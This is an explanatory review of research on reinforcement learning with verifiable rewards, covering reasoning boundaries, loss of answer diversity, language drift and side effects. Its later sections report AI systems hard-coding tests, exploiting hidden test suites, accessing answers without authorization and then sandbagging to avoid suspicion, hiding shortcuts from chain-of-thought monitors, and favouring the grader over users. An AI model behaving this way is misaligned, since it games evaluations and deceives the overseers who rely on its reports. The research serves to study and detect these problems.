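With $k$ = 256, the slope of pass@$k$ with respect to the success rate is 256 at a success rate of zero and about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> at a success rate of one in eight. If a model gets one of eight rollouts right, more training on that question can still raise pass@1 but will probably add almost nothing to pass@256. The training can also make unusual solutions less likely, and some other problem may require them.

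They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH questions for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems as training went on, so the total solved can fall even when some problems are newly solved.

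Some of the apparent gains are noise. If a problem's success rate stays the same and one of 512 attempts succeeds, that success is equally likely to come before or after training. If five succeed, the chance that all five come after training is 3%. Problems with several successes after training and none before are therefore much better evidence of a real gain.

In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on questions for which all eight rollouts were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests, which they take as confirmation that RLVR can extend what a model solves. A less interesting explanation is that the updates, which never reinforced a success, may have helped by spreading probability over more kinds of answers. Their update rule, unlike GRPO, still lowers the probabilities of wrong answers when a whole group fails. The model could also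 already solve many of the questions with more attempts, since a question with a pass@256 of 90% still produces eight wrong rollouts 93% of the time.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to questions with few successes and skips those with at least four successes in eight attempts. It kept pass@256 at or slightly above the base model's level on three tests and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. With GRPO, pass@256 on the AIME fell to 46.7%. The study ran each method once, on one model, so the three-problem gain is weak evidence that the method expanded the model's abilities. The study gives stronger evidence that developers can avoid most of the loss.

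*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems the base model rarely solves. In the paper's simplified model, a training run can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. The proposed remedy protects solutions the base model already had but does not find new ones.

### Longer problems than pretraining contained

The best-known case that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities is ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites it for gains on synthetic reasoning tasks on which base models did badly. But we can't tell from a base model's failure whether its pretraining covered the skills involved. To control what pretraining covered, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained their own models,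 with 100 million parameters each, on text they had generated.

The text consisted of word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as counting the animals in several zoos. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as right only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

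On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. Training on much harder problems did not work as well.

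The result on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the strongest evidence for new abilities. The base model almost never solved them in 128 attempts, and they were longer than any problem in pretraining or in this reinforcement learning run. The gain therefore counts as new by both the practical limit on attempts and the length of the reasoning.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining text covered an unfamiliar setting, such as schools instead of zoos. That text included only the simplest problems, with two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model had to learn the basic steps in pretraining before reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them.

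Mid-training, here ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, also helped. With the same total computation, combining it with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Most of the computation had to go to reinforcement learning for the hardest problems, but a small share was enough for problems with 11 to 14 operations.

These tiny models were trained only on artificial arithmetic, so the thresholds won't carry over to a large model. Still, the experiment explains why Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team could both be right. Standard math tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, while ProRL's gains came on tasks that pretraining had covered less well.

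*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how better use of old skills could produce new ones. The chance of getting a chain of reasoning right shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. Suppose a problem needs 30 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts, and pass@256 is 0.6%. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 21% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach under any practical limit on attempts.

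### Borrowing a few tokens

If training only makes answers that were already likely more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They gave the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to Qwen3-4B-Base and to a version of it that they had trained with GRPO.

They first used an approximate sampling method to raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescale the results. This recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The sampler also left more answers unfinished (22.4% instead of 12.2%), a practical problem that may explain part of the failure.

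Next, they let the base model write and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every position. Where these differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token instead. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The first token taken from the trained model was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain.

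The later choices were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" at fixed places cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens in successful answers to hard problems were ordinary wording changes.

With more attempts, the three compared as follows:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
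| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid stays 6.1 points ahead of the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), so the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be due to chance. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation per attempt than either model alone.

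*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), the most recent evidence for the skeptical side, reports that RLVR changes the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. However, this is only one kind of representation, and a model could learn to combine steps differently without changing it.

By December 2026, the main findings no longer conflict much. On problems that pretraining covered well, ordinary RLVR mostly makes the model more reliable, and training for a long time on the same questions reduces the range of problems it can solve. Training on problems slightly harder than those the model solves reliably has extended that range in controlled tasks. How far this extends in the largest runs is unknown, because none of the models compared has more than 32 billion parameters.

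Frontier models have solved long-standing mathematical problems. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) attribute such advances primarily to larger-scale reinforcement learning, particularly RLVR. In practical terms, these successes are hard to describe as mere gains in reliability. A base model might find the same proof given enough attempts, but a proof with hundreds of steps could take more attempts than anyone could ever run.

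### Fewer kinds of answer

Training a model to maximize its success rate does not reward varied answers. In an example from *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns probability 0.7 to the answer being "yes" and 0.3 to it being "no". Training it to imitate data with those proportions would preserve the split. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, so further attempts add nothing.

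Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how training changed the variety of their 4-billion-parameter model's answers. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), while the trained model wrote 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its tokens were as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large $k$. Adding a small KL penalty during training made pass@128 much worse in their runs.

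UpSkill instead rewards variety during training. Each prompt begins with a strategy number from 1 to 5, and the model earns the usual reward for a right answer plus a bonus for writing text that is typical of that strategy:

$$\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, z)}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5} \pi(y_t \mid s_t, z')}.$$

Here $z$ is the strategy number. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under strategy 1 and 0.1 under each of the other four, the average is 0.2 and the bonus is log 3, or about 1.1. A token that is equally likely under all five gets no bonus. At test time, the model makes one attempt with each strategy number.

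In a toy arithmetic task, ordinary GRPO ended with the same score for one attempt and for five, 79.3%. UpSkill reached 89.7% with five attempts, but its single-attempt score was only 39.0%. On GSM8K, Shah and colleagues trained three larger models on 2,000 problems and tested them on 500. These are the changes in pass@5 compared with the untrained model:

| Model | Correctness reward only | With the variety bonus |
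|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

The Qwen and Llama models kept their single-attempt accuracy. But Llama's gain from the bonus was only about four problems, and the researchers plotted only runs that met a minimal test of success, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The method also failed badly on the distilled model and did not improve results on a programming test. The results are most useful as evidence that training can preserve variety without always reducing accuracy.

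### Compared with imitation

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, while SFT can teach from solutions the model would never write. Sullivan and Koller compared the two on GSM8K, using three small base models and five random seeds for each method. The verifier read the last answer in the text, but the untrained models often answered the question and then went on to invent and answer another. The table therefore gives the base models' accuracy with the first or last answer counted:

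| Model | Base, first or last answer | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% |

SFT worked better than RLVR for the two models that rarely succeeded, but worse for the one that often did. About two thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after its answer, since only 20% of its last answers were right before training.

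Sullivan and Koller take the Llama and Gemma gains as a clear sign of new behavior, the weakest of the senses above. If Llama had an 8% chance on every problem, it would have a 99.5% chance of solving each one at least once in 64 attempts. A real test has easy and hard problems, so the average alone can't show how many became newly solvable.

Training on one task can also damage a model's other abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) propose that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the base model, a principle they call RL's Razor. According to Sullivan and Koller, Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting by the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one on prompts from the new task.

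The earlier formula for the best policy suggests why the two methods could differ. Suppose a base model solves a question 25% of the time in its own various ways. If it keeps only those solutions, in the same proportions, its KL divergence from the base model is log 4, or about 1.4. If SFT teaches it always to write one textbook solution that it would have written once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. (These figures measure the divergence as the KL penalty does. Shenfeld and colleagues swap the two models in the formula, which changes the numbers.)

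A training run may not end at the solution closest to the base model, and distance on one task is only an indirect measure of what the model has forgotten elsewhere. But if RL's Razor holds, forgetting is linked to the dispute over new abilities. A method that stays close to the base model preserves more of its existing abilities, but for the same reason is less likely to find solutions far from what the base model usually produces.

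## Observed side effects: shortcuts, unreadable reasoning and reward-seeking

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a rollout with the correct answer the same reward whether the model calculated cleanly, reasoned in a mixture of two languages or found the answer key. DeepSeek constrained only the format of R1-Zero's reasoning so that it could watch how the reasoning developed. Training still changes reasoning that isn't graded, because the update raises the probability of every token in a successful rollout. Habits that tend to precede rewarded answers therefore become more common, even if nobody wanted them.

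### Rewards that models learned to exploit

DeepSeek used a learned reward for helpfulness in R1's last training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against this reward led to reward hacking, so DeepSeek limited it to 400 steps. This happened even though DeepSeek had taken some care with the reward model's training data. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of replies four times, with their order shuffled, and DeepSeek dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. It also kept the preferred and rejected replies about equally long so that the reward model would not simply favor length.

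Fixed rules, which DeepSeek used for math and code, also have gaps. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognizes leap years, and the tests try 1900, 2000 and 2024. A program that stores those three answers passes without any rule for leap years. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely hard-code test cases, train on the test set and play down problems in their work to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate itself. Models trained in these games often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

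*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects more elaborate cases from recent models. METR, which tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic described a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

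Such cases show that the behavior occurs, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, partly because the number of detected cheats depends on how hard the evaluators look. Still, the cases suggest that Zhang's small experiment with leaky Python tests may understate the risk of cheating by agents. An agent that can open files can look for the tests, and this trick works on many tasks.

Learning shortcuts may also affect a model's behavior outside the training tasks. In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models trained this way begin to treat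 the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

The researchers had supplied the cheats, so the study shows what can follow once a model hacks its reward, but not how often ordinary training leads to reward hacking. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the shortcut as acceptable, so taking it no longer goes against instructions. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted behavior.

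### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

If a model discusses a shortcut in its reasoning before taking it, penalizing that reasoning to discourage shortcuts can backfire, according to evidence from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

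Suppose, for example, that a model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut. Suppose also that honest attempts pass 40% of the time and shortcuts always pass.

| Kind of attempt | Share of rollouts | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 0.40 | −0.045 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 27% | 0.50 | +0.055 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 3% | 1.00 | +0.555 |

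The silent shortcut has by far the largest advantage, so it spreads fastest. A harsher penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of 1, mentioning a shortcut no longer gives an advantage, but the advantage of the silent shortcut rises to 0.69.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage containing these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

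The 61% drop greatly overstates how much open hacking declined. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer of the telltale words. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had increased.

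Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The hacking terms stayed about equally common throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, since training with exploitable tests could have caused that without the penalty. This was also a small run, not part of any production model.

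Google cited the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek had applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but had applied the harmlessness reward to the reasoning too. If Google's result carries over, the harmlessness reward may have trained R1 not to write down some unsafe thoughts.

### Mixed languages and private shorthand

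R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese was more visible and less worrying. DeepSeek attributes it to the base model's pretraining on several languages, mainly these two. Grading answers as right or wrong did not discourage the switching.

For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If 30 of 200 words are in Chinese and the target is English, the reward is 0.85. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. Excluding the format reward, a right answer with this mixed reasoning earns 1.85 and a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 1, so correctness still matters much more than language consistency.

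When DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward, the reward slightly lowered performance. The company kept it because people found the output easier to read. The drop might mean that switching languages helps the model reason, but it could also have other causes. Any second reward can favor some rollouts for reasons other than correctness, and suppressing even a useless habit may lower performance.

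Sullivan and Koller point out that language mixing may not count as a departure from human language, since bilingual people do it too. They are more concerned with *language drift*, in which a model's writing becomes nonstandard or, in extreme cases, illegible. A mild example is the style that users of Anthropic's models call "Claudish", which turns "only owners can merge" into "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." A more extreme example is a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during a METR evaluation, that includes the line "Ear illusions."

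Jose, cited by Sullivan and Koller, found in 2025 that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models made the models perform considerably worse. This suggests that the passages are useful to the models. But removing them also leaves a model with a context unlike those it normally writes, which could hurt performance even if the passages carried no information.

### Three theorems about drift

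Sullivan and Koller's main contribution is a mathematical argument about which kinds of training allow language drift. Let $H(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ in reply to the prompt $x$. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the argument only needs it to exist. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(H(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

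The drift is large if the model rarely writes things that people would write, and infinite if it gives even one possible human reply a probability of zero.

The first theorem is that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct a policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They mix this policy with the starting model, which they use with probability $1/(n+1)$. As $n$ grows, the expected reward never falls, because the constructed policy always gives the best answer. The probability of every other chain of thought shrinks toward zero, so the drift grows without limit.

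The drift grows slowly, however. Ordinary reasoning becomes $n+1$ times less likely, which adds about $\log(n+1)$ to the drift. A model that used its original style only once in a million replies would have an extra drift of about 14. The practical danger is that reasoning could become unreadable in almost every reply while the drift is still far from infinite.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does have an upper limit on how far it can move a model from human writing. SFT lowers the model's loss on a fixed distribution of example texts. The loss would rise sharply if the model gave any of those texts almost zero probability, so the model has to stay within some distance of the examples, which are themselves a fixed distance from human writing.

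The limit is finite but can be enormous. It depends on the largest ratio between the probability that a person writes some text and that text's probability in the training data. If people write a text once in 1,000 replies, but its probability in the training data is 10<sup>−50</sup>, the ratio is 10<sup>47</sup>. SFT on unreadable chains of thought would also teach a model to write unreadably. In practice, SFT is safer more because its examples are readable than because the limit exists.

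The third theorem shows that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance, and suggest this may explain why R1's language reward lowered performance.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem's measure of drift includes changes in the answer. Suppose people solve a problem correctly half the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes. If it chooses a wrong human solution 1% of the time, its drift is 1.6, and if it does so 0.01% of the time, its drift is 3.9. Both the reward and the drift have gone up, although a person might have written every sentence.

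Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift in the theorem. They reply that human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers on a problem too hard for people, so a model that kept this reasoning but gave right answers would be using the words with a different meaning. That is true, but the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely manage. The theorems assume that people write every possible text with some probability, which includes readable solutions to hard problems. Whether training finds them is an empirical question.

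### From "permits" to "causes"

The first theorem shows only that a run can drift without losing reward, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR does not cause drift by itself. There is reason to expect little drift under a KL penalty, because the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses. Its reasoning is therefore as readable as the reference model's correct solutions. RL's Razor also supports expecting little drift.

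They therefore suggest that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If the base model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing solutions more common, but if it can't, the search for new behavior may also produce new ways of writing.

Their experiments used the same three small models and grade-school problems as their comparison of RLVR with SFT. Since they couldn't measure drift directly, they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the guesses came from models of the same family, trained the same way but with different random seeds.

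The table gives the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. Negative numbers mean that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The comparison at similar accuracy uses checkpoints where RLVR and SFT had reached about the same score.

| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Chat models | similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
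| Same family and training | best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Same family and training | similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

This fits the hypothesis. Llama and Gemma rarely solved the problems before training, and their reasoning became harder to follow under RLVR than under SFT. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and showed no such difference. For Llama and Gemma, even models trained the same way were worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run produced its own style of reasoning. If this happens in large models, developers can't rely on one model to monitor the reasoning of another trained the same way.

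Three models are a small sample, though, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. The test may also measure something other than drift. SFT taught the models to imitate the dataset's worked solutions, a style the chat models probably know well. Reasoning in a different order, or doing more of the work near the end, would make the answer harder to guess without making the reasoning any less human.

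In one of the paper's examples of drift, a Llama solution confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. That could be a new use of words, but a billion-parameter model also makes such mistakes without reinforcement learning. The experiments provide some evidence that RLVR on hard tasks makes reasoning less predictable to other models. They don't test the third theorem, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

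### Siding with the grader

Even readable reasoning may not reveal why a model behaves as it does. A model that tries to do what its user asks and one that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user asks. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, looked for a way to tell the two apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

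Their method changes that belief by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing Python lists and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy tends to write lists the way the grader in its documents prefers, the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. Stating the preferences in the prompt works less well, because a model may recognize the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote the code that users would prefer.

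The documents must describe opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. The researchers also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please.

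They then applied it to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken without safety training. One test asks the model to promise honesty and then gives it a task that it can complete only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of rollouts that broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
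| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the late checkpoint's behavior. The checkpoint could keep its promises but mostly did so when it believed that this would be rewarded. The documents did not teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate before it had read any.

Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's style also tended to grow during the run, though more on some tests than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Without this control, the trend could simply mean that later checkpoints respond more strongly to anything they read.

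In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In work that Højmark and colleagues also cite, Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward.

The o3 result is strong evidence that these checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader, at least on coding tasks. But it comes from one run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that released models receive. That training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders reward looking well-behaved.

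### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Several groups have begun to model how such a trait spreads. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. Let $L$ be the log-odds of a behavior, and let $g$ be the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives in the same group. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g,$$

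where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior is common after training if it was common before, if the reward strongly favors it, or both. With the constant fitted on a single run, a version of the equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. Using measurements from before training, the equation for behaviors also predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards.

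The same reasoning suggests why variety matters. Suppose a narrow trick starts out in 10% of rollouts and works in only one environment (a type of task with its own tools and verifier). Reward-seeking starts at 0.1% but works everywhere. Each training step adds 0.01 to the log-odds of whatever works in that step's environment. Ignoring competition between the two, 1,000 steps have these effects:

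| Environments | Narrow trick, in its own environment | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 99.96% | 0.1% → 96% |
| 100 | 10% → 11% | 0.1% → 96% |

When 1,000 training steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each narrow trick is reinforced for only ten steps, while the general strategy is reinforced for all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model in which even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough, leads to the same hypothesis.

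Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Honest problem-solving also works across environments, and reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where the verifier's judgments differ from the developer's intentions, for example where tests pass an incorrect program.

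Developers usually counter narrow tricks by varying the training, as with the different harnesses used for Inkling 2 Small. Lambert estimates that current reinforcement learning uses roughly a million environments. If the prediction holds at that scale, adding environments will reduce habits that exploit one verifier but may strengthen a habit of working out what any given verifier rewards. Fixing the gaps in the verifiers would weaken both kinds of habit.

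### Which part of training is responsible

A finished model's behavior is hard to trace to verifiable rewards, because pretraining, mid-training, preference rewards and distillation may also have shaped it. The pretraining text, for example, may have included discussions of AI systems that cheat. GPT-5's strange fragments and GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits are therefore real findings about those models, but only weak evidence about the effects of RLVR.

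Comparing checkpoints from one run is more informative. The early and late o3 checkpoints share the same pretraining, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not disclosed the full mix of rewards in that run, and any reward the model can predict might have had the same effect, whether a fixed check or a model produced it. The Beam equation also does not distinguish between these two sources.

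Separating them would take two runs from the same checkpoint on the same tasks, one with a fixed check and one with a learned reward. Google's pair of runs and DeepSeek's test of its language reward come close to this design, but both varied only an addition to the main reward. Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with SFT from the same starting models, but those models had only about a billion parameters and wrote at most 256 tokens per answer.
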